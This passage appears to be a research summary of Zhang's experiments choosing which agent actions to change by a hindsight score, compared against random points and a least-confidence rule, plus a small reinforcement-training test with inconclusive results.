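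One of the scores was based on how likely each action looked in hindsight. Changing the action at points selected using this score raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. Zhang also tried changing the action at random points, selecting the alternatives in the same way. The hindsight score's advantage over random points was only 3.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Much of the 8.5-point improvement may therefore have come from trying several actions and keeping the best, rather than from finding the decisive mistakes.

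A simpler rule, which chose the action the model was least confident about, gained the same 8.5 points. It picked the same place as the hindsight score in 23 of the 30 games.

Zhang also ran a short training test. After six updates, a model trained with hindsight information completed 70 of 128 tasks and one trained without it completed 72, both down from 77 before training. Only 7 of the 96 groups of attempts in the hindsight run had any variation in reward, so the model had little to learn from, and the test can't show whether the information helps.
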